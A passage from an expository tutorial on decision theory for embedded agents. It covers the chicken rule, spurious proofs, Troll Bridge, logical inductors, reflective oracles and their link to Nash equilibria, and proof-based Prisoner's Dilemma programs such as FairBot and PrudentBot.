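The tutorial also translates modal UDT, an agent that handles more actions and outcomes. It lists every provable statement of the form "if I take this action, I get this outcome", finds the best outcome on the list, and takes an action listed with it. Modal UDT has no separate chicken rule because its search has much the same effect. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best possible outcome, which would make the action a candidate. Modal UDT searches in the order that Benson-Tilsen found to be the only safe one.

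### What the agent assumes about actions it won't take

The chicken rule works, but Benson-Tilsen has doubts about it because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule from its code if it could. The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. In one framework, an agent that takes any action to which it assigns probability zero may only assign those actions an infinitely small probability instead.

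*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a related worry about an agent that pictures a number immediately before choosing it and at no other time. Somebody with a scan of its brain could show that it will choose 5. If the agent knew this as a proven fact, the chicken rule would require it to take the 10. The rule assumes that the agent's action cannot be derived from anything the agent knows, but physical agents may reveal their choices in ways that have little to do with their reasons.

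Nesov came to think that the rule achieves less than he had hoped. At first he saw it as a way to construct counterfactual worlds, because PA cannot refute any of the agent's possible actions, so each one is consistent with PA. But we could get the same effect by replacing the agent with an equivalent program whose output PA cannot determine. To do this, we would have to find every place where the world depends on the agent, which was the original problem.

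The accounts can also be strange. In Newcomb's problem, PA cannot prove that the agent won't two-box, but it can prove that only the chicken rule could make the agent two-box. The rule does this only if PA has proved that the agent won't two-box. So when the agent considers two-boxing, it is considering a world in which PA has proved something false. This does no harm here, because the payoff depends only on what the agent does.

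The chicken rule does harm if the payoff also depends on what PA proves. Suppose the 5 always pays 5, while the 10 pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays nothing. If PA is sound, any agent that takes the 10 gets 10. But PA proves that an agent with the chicken rule would get nothing for taking the 10, so the agent takes the 5.

### Garrabrant's probabilistic version

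An agent could use probabilities instead of proofs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and improves these probabilities over time. We can think of them as prices in a market where traders bet on statements.

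Garrabrant has considered an agent that repeatedly faces the five-and-ten problem and uses a logical inductor to predict its payoffs. It takes the 5 if its expected payoff is higher given the 5 than given the 10, and otherwise takes the 10. With some logical inductors, this agent settles on the 5. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the inductor's market and bets that the agent would get almost nothing if it took the 10. The bet lowers the agent's expected payoff given the 10, so the agent takes the 5. The bet was conditional on the agent taking the 10, so it is cancelled, and the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in every round.

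The probabilistic counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action whose probability falls below some small number ε. The agent then sometimes takes the 10, the trader loses money, and the agent learns to take the 10 in all but about a fraction ε of the rounds. Another remedy for this particular problem is to require the inductor to respect the rules of logic and give probability 1 to whatever has been proved. "A() = 10 implies U() = 10" has a short proof, so the trader could no longer make the 10 look bad. This remedy doesn't help when the agent has no such proof and must learn from experience.

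Exploration causes its own problems. Some actions are disastrous even if an agent takes them only occasionally. Exploring also shows the agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action reliably. In Garrabrant's example, the agent receives the amount it takes plus 100 times the probability that the inductor assigned to its taking the 5. An agent that reliably took the 5 would get about 105 per round. But the inductor cannot predict when the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whichever action the agent explores. Given that prediction, the 10 always pays five more than the 5, so the agent learns to take the 10 and gets little more than 10 per round.

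Demski and Garrabrant give the more familiar case of someone who applies to be a security guard and is interviewed by an excellent judge of character. The applicant might get away with stealing once as a random experiment, because the interviewer could not have predicted it, but would not get the job if they were the sort of person who steals.

### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem is a harder test of the chicken rule. Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that can cross a bridge or go through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, the stream is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10.

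*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier version of the problem without the troll. With its simple agent and the troll's payoffs, the programs are:

```
def U():
    if A() == "cross":
        if PA is inconsistent:
            return -10
        return 10
    return 0

def A():
    if provable("A() = cross implies U() = 10"):
        return "cross"
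    return "stream"
```

Let X be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. According to its code, PA must have proved that crossing pays 10.
3. PA can check that it has proved this, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA therefore proves both that the agent gets 10 and that it gets −10, so PA is inconsistent.
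5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. Dropping the supposition in line 2, we have shown that if the agent crosses, it gets −10. This is X.

So PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent takes the stream. If PA is consistent, the bridge would have been safe.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, because the agent reasons as though crossing could make PA inconsistent. He doesn't object to its decision not to cross. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its logic is consistent, so it has no proof that the bridge is safe.

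A probabilistic version produces a worse decision. The agent crosses if its probability of crossing is zero, and stays off the bridge if its probability of not crossing is zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, or takes the stream if the payoffs are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first clause. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing pays −10. It would then never cross for the expected payoff, so if it did cross, it would be because of the first clause, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent proves that crossing pays −10.

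The agent would give up the 10 however small the loss from the explosion, even 0.000001, and even if it thought its logic almost certainly sound. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor also fails. It might cross safely many times, getting 10 each time, then find the argument and never choose to cross again.

It is less clear how far this applies to agents with limited time. Löb's theorem is about everything PA can prove, whereas such an agent acts only on the proofs it has found. Andrew Critch has proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, so limited time alone does not remove the problem. Whether a particular agent is affected depends on what it can prove about its own search. An agent that learns from rewards and doesn't reason about proofs can avoid the problem. If it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, it crosses,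 gets 10 and keeps crossing.

One reader of the post thinks the agent's reasoning is sensible. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge will blow up. Demski grants that this reasoning isn't obviously wrong, but he compares it with choosing a move in chess. A player who rejects a move because "I would have to be insane to play it" hasn't yet worked out what the move does. The move may look insane only because the player always rejects it. The reader replies that Troll Bridge is unusual because the agent can prove that crossing would be insane before considering its consequences, and asks whether this could ever happen in chess.

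Another reader, Stuart, points out that the argument depends on the agent's default action. Demski answers that we can change the troll to match the agent, so that the troll still punishes crossing for a bad reason. He concludes that agents need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but that the rule makes them vulnerable to Troll Bridge. A full theory of counterfactuals might solve both problems, but Troll Bridge may also be too hard.

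### Logics that block Löb's theorem

We could instead change the logic so that Löb's theorem can no longer be derived. Ahrenbach does this for logics of knowledge and belief, in which □P means that an agent knows or believes P. Many standard logics of knowledge include the axiom "if the agent knows P, then P" for every P. If Löb's theorem can also be derived in such a logic, the agent knows every statement, including false ones.

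The proof of Löb's theorem needs self-referential sentences such as L. It also needs the agent to know the logical consequences of what it knows, to know every theorem of its logic, and to know that it knows whatever it knows. Ahrenbach drops the last requirement, which corresponds to line 3 of the proof above. In one of the two resulting logics, an agent believes P only if, as far as it can tell, it might know P, but it need not believe that it believes P.

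These logics are consistent, but they don't directly help an agent that searches for proofs in PA. Line 3 holds for PA because a program can check proofs, so we cannot drop it while □ still means "PA proves". Ahrenbach leaves open how agents based on the new logics would behave in games. Löb's theorem is also useful, since programs that read each other's code can use it to cooperate.

In a related problem, an agent must prove that a successor's reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this proof if the successor uses the same logic. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Such agents can still undervalue actions they never take, as Garrabrant's example shows.

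### Should a deliberating agent predict its own action?

The trouble arises when an agent asks what it will do while it is still deciding, and some philosophers would reject that question. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn defends the principle, which he first stated in 1977, that a model of a decision should not assign probabilities to the actions under consideration. Isaac Levi summarised a similar view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Spohn's reason is that the agent first forms an intention from its beliefs and desires. It may then believe that it will carry out the intention, but this belief plays no part in forming the intention.

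On this view, an agent has a separate set of probabilities for each action it might take, and it treats the action as having no causes. It never has to condition on an action of probability zero, so the 0/0 problem doesn't arise. The agent's knowledge of its own habits also doesn't make the 10 look bad.

The chicken rule has a similar purpose but is weaker than Spohn's principle. It prevents PA from proving that the agent won't take an action, while the principle excludes any probability for the agent's own actions, even one half. Garrabrant's exploring agent therefore violates the principle, since it uses the probabilities of its own actions to decide when to explore. Spohn's principle limits what a theorist can include in a model, whereas the chicken rule is part of the agent's program and works even if the agent can read all of its code.

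This difference matters for an agent that is part of its world. Leaving the action out of the model requires separating the agent from everything else, including any copies and predictions of it. Demski and Garrabrant describe this separation as most of the work. It is easy for a theorist who designs the problem and then inserts an agent, but the agent has to do it from inside the world.

Spohn writes that his attitude to the principle has become "a bit more sophisticated" since Wlodek Rabinowicz critically examined the arguments for it. He now also uses models in which the agent represents its own decision as one of the causes. He suggests that an agent in Newcomb's problem may have been committed to one-boxing all along, so that its decision influenced both the prediction and the action. He argues that one-boxing is then rational even for a causal decision theorist.

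Demski and Garrabrant's discussion of human choice suggests a reply to the original thesis. Someone offered either $10 or $5 usually knows in advance that they will take the $10. If they try to imagine taking the $5, they may think something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind". They still see that the $5 is worse, so predicting their choice doesn't stop them from choosing well. Spohn could answer that the prediction follows from an intention they already have. But this would concede that an agent can know its action while it compares the alternatives, as long as that knowledge doesn't affect how it values them. In the five-and-ten problem, the knowledge does affect the agent's valuation, because the agent proves that it won't take the 10 and therefore values the 10 at nothing.

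## How can an oracle tell an agent what that same agent will do?

An agent that searches for proofs about its own action can go wrong even when the proofs are valid. An oracle could tell the agent its action directly, but the agent might then do the opposite. The game Matching Pennies shows the difficulty. Two players, Even and Odd, each show heads or tails. Even wins a dollar if the sides match, and Odd wins it if they differ.

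Fallenstein and colleagues suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each knows the other's source code and the exact state of the world. If each could use this knowledge to predict the other correctly, then whenever Even showed heads, Odd would predict this and show tails. But Even would have predicted the tails and shown tails as well. Whatever the two programs show, one of them loses, and the loser would have foreseen this and switched, so none of the four outcomes is possible if both predictions are correct.

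Programs that simulate each other in full never finish. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore considers programs that simulate their opponent for a fixed number of steps and use a default move if the simulation has not finished by then. A program that simulates more steps can forecast one that simulates fewer, but for any program, however complicated, some other program can forecast its moves.

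Howard credits Ken Binmore with the idea of players with their Gödel numbers, which encode their programs, written on their foreheads. In Binmore's own version, in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), the machines exchange Gödel numbers before they play. Because they still cannot predict each other perfectly while playing, Binmore concludes that perfect rationality is "an unattainable ideal".

A halting oracle does not help, because it only answers questions about ordinary programs, and Odd is no longer one once it uses the oracle to choose. A stronger oracle of the same kind would not help either. No oracle can give a definite and correct answer to "does this program return 1?" for every program that uses it and halts, because one such program asks the oracle about itself and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, as Rebel did with `returns_one`.

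### The reflective oracle

A reflective oracle gives up definite answers in a few cases. jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, traces its development. Benja Fallenstein first worked with statements of logic and a predicate for their truth, and Paul Christiano suggested using Turing machines instead. (The username belongs to Jessica Taylor, who wrote the main paper on these oracles with Fallenstein and Christiano.)

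The machines in question can flip coins, with any rational probability of heads, and can call the oracle O. A query consists of a machine M and a rational number p between 0 and 1. Roughly, it asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M must return 0 or 1 and must halt with probability 1, but it may call O itself. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

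- If P(M() = 1) > p, then O(M, p) returns 1 with certainty.
- If P(M() = 1) < p, then O(M, p) returns 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer and may choose between them at random, with any probabilities.

Separate calls to the oracle return independent answers, even when the query is the same. Suppose instead that the oracle gave the same answer to everyone who made a given query, and that Even chose its side in Matching Pennies by calling the oracle. Odd could then make the same query, learn which side Even would show, and win every time. With independent answers, Odd can learn how likely Even is to show heads but not which side it will show.

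### The liar machine

The following machine asks the oracle about itself and returns the opposite of the answer:

```
def M():
    return 1 - O(M, 0.5)
```

Let r be the probability that O(M, 0.5) returns 1. M then returns 1 with probability 1 − r.

- If 1 − r were greater than 0.5, the oracle would have to return 1 with certainty. Then r = 1 and 1 − r = 0, a contradiction.
- If 1 − r were less than 0.5, the oracle would have to return 0 with certainty. Then r = 0 and 1 − r = 1, another contradiction.

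So 1 − r = 0.5, and the oracle gives each answer with probability 0.5. M therefore returns 1 half the time, which is exactly the case in which the oracle may randomise. No other probabilities are consistent, so every reflective oracle answers this way.

By the same reasoning, if we change the threshold to 0.9, the oracle returns 1 with probability 0.1 and the liar returns 1 with probability 0.9. The liar can make the oracle randomise only at the threshold the liar asks about. If asked about the original liar, the oracle always returns 1 for a threshold of 0.4 and always returns 0 for a threshold of 0.6.

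A machine that does what the oracle predicts, `return O(M, 0.5)`, returns 1 with the same probability r as the oracle. The two conditions allow r to be 0, 0.5 or 1, so reflective oracles can differ from one another.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

Finding a correct answer for one machine is easy, but a reflective oracle has to be right about infinitely many machines at once, and those machines may query it about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

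We can describe an oracle by a list that gives, for each query, the probability that the oracle returns 1. This list determines how likely each machine is to return 1 when it uses the oracle. The machines' probabilities in turn determine the correct entry for each query, which is 1 for some queries, 0 for others, and any number from 0 to 1 where a machine's probability equals the threshold. The oracle is reflective if every entry in its list is correct.

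For the liar, the list contains one number, r. The correct answer is 1 if r is below 0.5 and 0 if r is above it, so its graph is a horizontal line at height 1 that drops to height 0 at r = 0.5. We need a point where the answer equals r, which is where the graph meets the diagonal. If the oracle could return only definite answers, the graph would have a gap at 0.5 and the diagonal would pass through it. Because the oracle can randomise at r = 0.5, any answer from 0 to 1 is allowed there. These answers form a vertical line that fills the gap, and the diagonal crosses it at height 0.5.

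Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this picture to many numbers, and a later generalisation extends it to infinitely many. The theorem requires every list to have at least one correct list, any mixture of two correct lists to be correct, and correctness to carry over to limits. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because the effects of a tiny change in the oracle's answers could build up over a long run.

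The proof therefore adds a second list, which gives a value to every possible state of every machine, and compares each state only with the next one:

- A machine that has returned 1 has value 1, and one that has returned 0 has value 0.
- If the next step is an ordinary calculation, the value equals that of the next state.
- If the next step is a coin flip or an oracle call, the value is the average of the values of the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

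These rules carry over to limits, so the theorem gives a pair of lists that satisfies all the conditions. For a machine that halts with probability 1, the value then equals the probability that it returns 1, so the oracle's answers are correct.

This proof does not provide a way to find the answers. For a finite set of queries that lead only to one another, with a limit on the number of calls, Fallenstein and colleagues give a method that turns each query into a player in a game. The liar needs three players. The main player's choice stands for the oracle's answer. Choosing 0 has a payoff of 0.5, the threshold, while choosing 1 has a payoff equal to whatever the liar would return. Calculating that payoff requires a separate oracle answer for the liar to reverse, which a copy of the main player supplies. An auxiliary player keeps the copy's probabilities equal to the main player's by playing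 a variant of Matching Pennies against the copy. At equilibrium, when no player can gain by changing strategy alone, the main player chooses 1 half the time. Any algorithm that finds such equilibria can therefore find the oracle's answers. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gives a constructive proof for all queries together, although a program can only approximate the resulting oracle.

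### What the oracle reveals and what it withholds

Each answer is a single bit, but repeated queries reveal a machine's output probability to any precision. Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle returns 0 for a threshold of 0.5, then 1 for 0.25, 0 for 0.375 and 0 for 0.3125, so the probability is between 0.25 and 0.3125. Each query halves the interval, and ten queries narrow it to a width of less than 0.001. *reflective oracles and superationality* states that finding the probability to within δ takes a number of queries proportional to log(1/δ).

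If a query names the exact probability, the oracle may answer at random. The search still converges to the true value, because that value is an endpoint of both halves. The agent can also ask about more than single bits. To find out whether a machine's output has some computable property, it asks about a new machine that runs the first one and checks the output for that property.

The oracle does not reveal how a random choice will turn out. The liar can learn that it returns 1 half the time, but not what it will return on this run. If an agent repeats a query and gets both answers, it knows that the probability is exactly p. If it keeps getting the same answer, the probability could still be exactly p, because the oracle is allowed to randomise in that case but does not have to.

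The oracle also does not reveal whether a machine halts, even though later definitions allow queries about machines that may run forever. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a version in which each machine has a value q, and the oracle returns 1 for thresholds below q and 0 for thresholds above it. If a machine returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts, q can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle treats the remaining 0.2 as if the machine had returned 0 or 1.

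Suppose we want to know whether an ordinary program halts, and we ask the oracle about a machine that runs the program and then returns 1. If the program halts, q is 1. If it never halts, q can be anything, including 1, so the oracle's answers may be the same in both cases. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that reflective oracles cannot in general serve as halting oracles. In an earlier version that jessicata describes, the oracle returned 0 for any program that might fail to halt, which would have revealed whether the program halts.

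Finally, the oracle gives no reasons. A proof that Count returns 1 contains an argument about Count's loop, whereas the oracle's answer is just a 1. An agent that learns from the oracle that it is likely to take some action does not learn which part of its code is responsible or what would have made it act differently.

### An agent that chooses by asking the oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues use a reflective oracle to build an agent that follows causal decision theory. It has two actions, 0 and 1. W(a) is the variant of the world program in which the fixed action a replaces the agent's output, and u assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. The agent cannot work out its expected utilities by running W many times, because W may contain other agents that would be doing the same thing. Instead, it uses a second machine, E, to turn the comparison into a question for the oracle:

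```
def E():
    difference = u(W(1)) - u(W(0))
    return flip((difference + 1) / 2)

def A():
    return O(E, 1/2)
```

Here `flip(c)` returns 1 with probability c and 0 otherwise. The agent never runs E, and only asks the oracle about it.

**Theorem.** If O is reflective, A() takes an action with the highest expected utility.

*Proof.* Let V(a) be the expected utility of W(a). Averaging over everything random in W gives

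P(E() = 1) = (V(1) − V(0) + 1) / 2.

This is greater than 1/2 exactly when V(1) > V(0), in which case the oracle returns 1 and the agent takes action 1. It is less than 1/2 exactly when V(1) < V(0), in which case the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes action 0. If the expected utilities are equal, both actions are best and the agent may take either.

Conversely, if A() always takes a best action, O satisfies both conditions for the query (E, 1/2). An agent with more than two actions can compare two of them, compare the better one with a third, and so on.

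In the paper's example, the agent gets $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. With utilities of 1 for $20 and 0.75 for $15, E returns 1 with probability

(0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375.

This probability is less than 1/2, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the $20. The agent would also take the $20 if the other action paid $19.99, because the oracle's answer is definite no matter how close the probability is to 1/2. An agent that estimated the probability by sampling would need a huge number of runs to detect such a small difference.

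The problem resembles the five-and-ten problem, but a spurious proof cannot mislead this agent. It could ask the oracle about A and learn that it is certain to take the $20. That would not change how it values the other action, because W(1) returns $15 whether or not the agent ever takes action 1. The agent avoids the five-and-ten problem only because whoever wrote W(a) already decided what would happen if it acted differently.

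### Games between such agents

The same construction works when the world program contains several of these agents. Each agent has its own E, which fixes that agent's action and lets the others choose theirs by calling the oracle.

In Matching Pennies, let 1 be heads and 0 tails, and let a win have utility 1 and a loss utility 0. Let x be the probability that Odd shows heads and y the probability that Even does. Even's expected utility is x for heads and 1 − x for tails, so its E returns 1 with probability x. Likewise, Odd's E returns 1 with probability 1 − y. Even therefore shows heads if x is above 1/2 and tails if x is below it, while Odd shows tails if y is above 1/2 and heads if y is below it. If x were above 1/2, Even would always show heads, so Odd would always show tails and x would be 0. If x were below 1/2, Even would always show tails, so Odd would always show heads and x would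 be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x is 1/2. Then y must also be 1/2, because otherwise Odd would always show the same side and x would be 0 or 1.

Both programs are still deterministic apart from their calls to the oracle, which has to randomise because any definite answer would be wrong. Each program can predict the other as well as anyone could, since it can learn the exact probability of heads.

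This result is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that the agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on their queries. The proof applies the previous theorem to each player, since in a Nash equilibrium every player chooses a best action given what the others do.

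Every Nash equilibrium also has a reflective oracle that produces it. We can prove this by fixing the oracle's answers to the players' queries so that they play that equilibrium, then using the fixed-point theorem to find consistent answers to all other queries. jessicata describes this as a one-to-one correspondence between reflective oracles and Nash equilibria. That is right for the answers used in the game, but many oracles can produce the same equilibrium because they may answer unrelated queries differently.

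The theorem treats players as programs inside a world program, which answers an old objection that game theory treats them as special objects when they should be ordinary parts of the world. It also resembles an earlier defence of equilibrium by James Joyce and Allan Gibbard, who ask whether an action would still be best once the agent took its own choice as evidence. If the players can predict each other, flipping a coin passes this test, but showing heads fails because it is evidence that the opponent has predicted heads.

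*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that it is not clear why players should learn to play any particular equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents do not have to learn one, because they all use the same oracle and its answers are already consistent with each other. But explaining why they play a particular equilibrium then requires explaining why they have that particular oracle.

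### The same code with different oracles

Different reflective oracles can make the same program behave differently. For example, in the stag hunt, a standard coordination game, two hunters each choose stag or hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3, whatever the other does. A hunter who chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too, and nothing otherwise. Suppose both hunters run the agent program A, where 1 means stag and 0 means hare.

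Dividing the payoffs by 4 gives utilities of 0.75 for hare and 1 or 0 for stag. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability s, E returns 1 with probability

(s − 0.75 + 1) / 2 = (s + 0.25) / 2.

This is above 1/2 if s is above 0.75 and below 1/2 if s is below 0.75. Since both hunters run the same program and put the same query, they choose stag with the same probability, which leaves three possibilities:

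| Probability that each hunter chooses stag | Probability that E returns 1 | Oracle's answer to (E, 1/2) | Average payoff for each hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | always 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 with probability 0.75 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.125 | always 0 | 3 |

The texts of A, E and the world program are the same in every row. So an agent could know all the code, and know that its oracle is reflective, and still be unable to work out what it will do. A sound formal system whose only assumption about the oracle is that it is reflective can prove only what holds in all three rows, so it cannot prove that the agent chooses stag or that it chooses hare. But the agent can find out which it will choose by querying the oracle a few times.

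The last row is a bad equilibrium. Each hunter chooses hare because the other does, and the oracle's answers are correct because both hunters act on them. A spurious proof also makes itself true, but in the five-and-ten problem the agent was wrong about what it would get for taking the 10. Here each hunter is right to think they would get nothing by choosing stag alone. The fault is in the combination of their choices, which neither hunter can correct alone.

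*reflective oracles and superationality* considers a different kind of program, which asks the oracle for both players' probabilities and then shifts slightly towards any change that would benefit both. Two such programs can still get stuck on hare, because small moves towards stag make them worse off. If both choose stag with the same probability, such moves help only once that probability exceeds 3/8. A program could get past this point by choosing stag more often at a temporary loss, and two copies would then reach the better equilibrium. But a program that would raise its probability of stag as high as 3/4 would get an average payoff of only 3/4 against an opponent that always chooses hare, when it could have had 3.

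Another approach is to keep the programs the same and choose a better oracle. In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) proposes choosing a reflective oracle whose outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other available outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player cooperates with the same probability as the other. Any shared probability is consistent, and he wants the oracle under which both always cooperate.

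The ordinary definition of Pareto optimality doesn't work here, because the oracle serves every possible machine. For each machine with a goal, another has the opposite goal, so no change of oracle is good for all of them. Garrabrant therefore ignores third parties that the players' programs never query the oracle about. The oracle must still give correct answers, so this method can only choose between equilibria that the programs already allow. It would help the stag hunters but not two copies of A in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting always gives a payoff one higher and every reflective oracle makes them defect.

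### The agent still has to describe itself

An oracle query contains the text of a machine, so an agent that asks about itself must submit its own program text, which the recursion theorem supplies. The theorem also covers the circular reference in games, where Even's E contains Odd's program, Odd's program refers to Odd's E, and Odd's E contains Even's program.

An agent can describe itself to the oracle using a program whose text differs from its own, as long as the two behave the same. The two conditions depend only on output probabilities, so a query about P from the first section gets the same answer as a query about Q at any threshold below 1. Both machines return 1 with probability 1, so at a threshold of exactly 1 the conditions leave the answer open, and the oracle may answer differently for each. If the agent submits a program that behaves differently from it, such as an outdated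 version of itself, it gets a correct answer about that program, and the oracle has no way to indicate the mistake.

In the example with $20 and $15, the agent needs even less. W(a) contains no other agents, and the fixed action a has already replaced the agent's own program, so A does not appear in E. The agent still needs W(a), which requires knowing where its action enters the world program.

### Using exploration to find counterfactuals

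An agent that doesn't have W(a) can use a reflective oracle to get the probabilities of what actually happens, including its own actions. But if the agent never takes the 10, it gets 0/0 when it calculates the expected payoff given that it takes the 10. In 2018 Nisan, who wrote *Counterfactuals, thick and thin*, designed an agent that avoids this problem by combining a reflective oracle with exploration.

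The post explains why probabilities alone are not enough. Suppose you guess that a coin will land heads, and it lands tails. How would it have landed if you had guessed tails? If we hold the coin fixed, it would still have landed tails. If we hold fixed the fact that your guess was wrong, it would have landed heads. The second answer is silly, but the joint probabilities of guesses and coins do not rule it out. Nisan calls both "thin" counterfactuals and says we need a "thick" concept to decide which is better. Nobody had formalised such a concept for uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

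Nisan's agent reports an expected utility for each action. The environment usually takes the action with the highest value, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. A hidden state, independent of this exploration, affects the payoff. The agent's observation encodes both the state and whether exploration will happen, in a code the agent does not know. The agent also receives the joint probabilities of observations, actions and payoffs. These probabilities depend on what the agent does, and the reflective oracle makes this circular definition consistent.

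For example, suppose the state is rain or sunshine, and the agent decides whether to take an umbrella. It observes that it is raining and that it will not explore, and it takes the umbrella. It always takes the umbrella after this observation, so it cannot look up what would happen if it left the umbrella behind. Instead, the agent keeps its belief that it is raining and drops the rest of the observation. On some rainy days, exploration made it leave the umbrella behind, and it can learn from those days what it would get without the umbrella.

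Because the agent does not know the code, it could match the observation with the wrong exploratory cases and learn what happens when it goes without an umbrella in sunshine. It therefore considers every matching and uses the one that would give it the highest expected utility overall. Since the agent chooses the thin counterfactual for its results, it needs no separate account of which one is natural.

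Nisan proves that this agent gets as much utility as any agent could under the same rules. When it does not explore, it takes the best action for the actual state. Its estimate for the action it takes is usually accurate. If utilities have a maximum size U and the agent is not exploring, the error is less than 4U√ε with probability at least 1 − √ε. With ε = 0.0001, the error is below 4% of U at least 99% of the time.

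The results assume that the payoff depends only on the action and the state, not on the reason for the action. Troll Bridge violates this assumption because the troll punishes the agent if it crosses for a bad reason. Nisan expected the agent would avoid crossing if the framework were extended to include the troll. He suggested that spreading exploration over many stages of the agent's reasoning might help, but had not worked this out.

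## Does each agent recognise other programs that decide as it does?

A UDT agent needs to recognise every place where the world depends on its decision, even where the code is written differently from its own. The agents below vary in how much difference they can handle.

Much of the research on this question concerns a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs that each receive the other's source code before choosing. The payoffs are the same as before: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

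### Comparing texts

The simplest program of this kind cooperates only with an exact copy of itself:

```
def CliqueBot(other):
    if other == own_source():
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to Howard, Preston McAfee and Moshe Tennenholtz. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and get 2 each. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. If one programmer submits CliqueBot, the other can do no better than submit it too, because CliqueBot defects against any other text, which can then get at most 1. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

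This cooperation is fragile, however. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect, although a comment doesn't change what a program does. Python and C++ versions would also defect against each other. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable texts, but would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

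### Proving that the other program cooperates

FairBot ignores how the other program is written and looks for a proof of what it will do:

```
def FairBot(other):
    if provable("other(FairBot) = cooperate"):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

If PA is sound, FairBot cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only if PA proves that the other program cooperates with it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if PA proves that the other does, so it might seem that neither can cooperate first.

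FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. Let F be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves F, then FairBot cooperates, so F is true. PA proves this implication, □F → F, from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves F. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Slepnev.

That proof uses the fact that both players are the same program. A second proof works for two FairBots with different texts. Let F be "the first cooperates with the second" and G be "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves each of the following:

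1. □G → F and □F → G, from the code of the two programs.
2. □(F and G) → (□F and □G), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
3. □(F and G) → (F and G), from lines 1 and 2.
4. F and G, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

So two FairBots cooperate even if their programmers used different languages. They can also use different formal systems, as long as both systems prove everything PA proves. Barasz and colleagues note that the two systems may even contradict each other. For example, one FairBot could use PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" and the other PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". The argument above uses only PA, so both programs find the proof they need.

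FairBot and the other "modal agents" decide only by whether certain statements about the opponent's actions are provable, so they can respond only to its behaviour. Barasz and colleagues show that a modal agent treats two programs alike if Peano Arithmetic proves that they act alike against every opponent. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it treats a rewritten copy of itself differently from an exact one.

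This makes modal agents tolerant of differences in text, but their opponents may not be, so two programs that behave identically can receive different payoffs. JustBot cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same test, so the two take the same action against every opponent. But an opponent could cooperate with FairBot's exact text and defect against everything else. JustBot would cooperate with this opponent and get 0, while FairBot would get 2.

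### Cooperating only with programs that respond

FairBot tests only whether the other program cooperates with it, not why, so it cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, even though defecting would give it a payoff of 3. PrudentBot adds a second test. It cooperates if PA proves that the other program cooperates with it, and a slightly stronger system proves that the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

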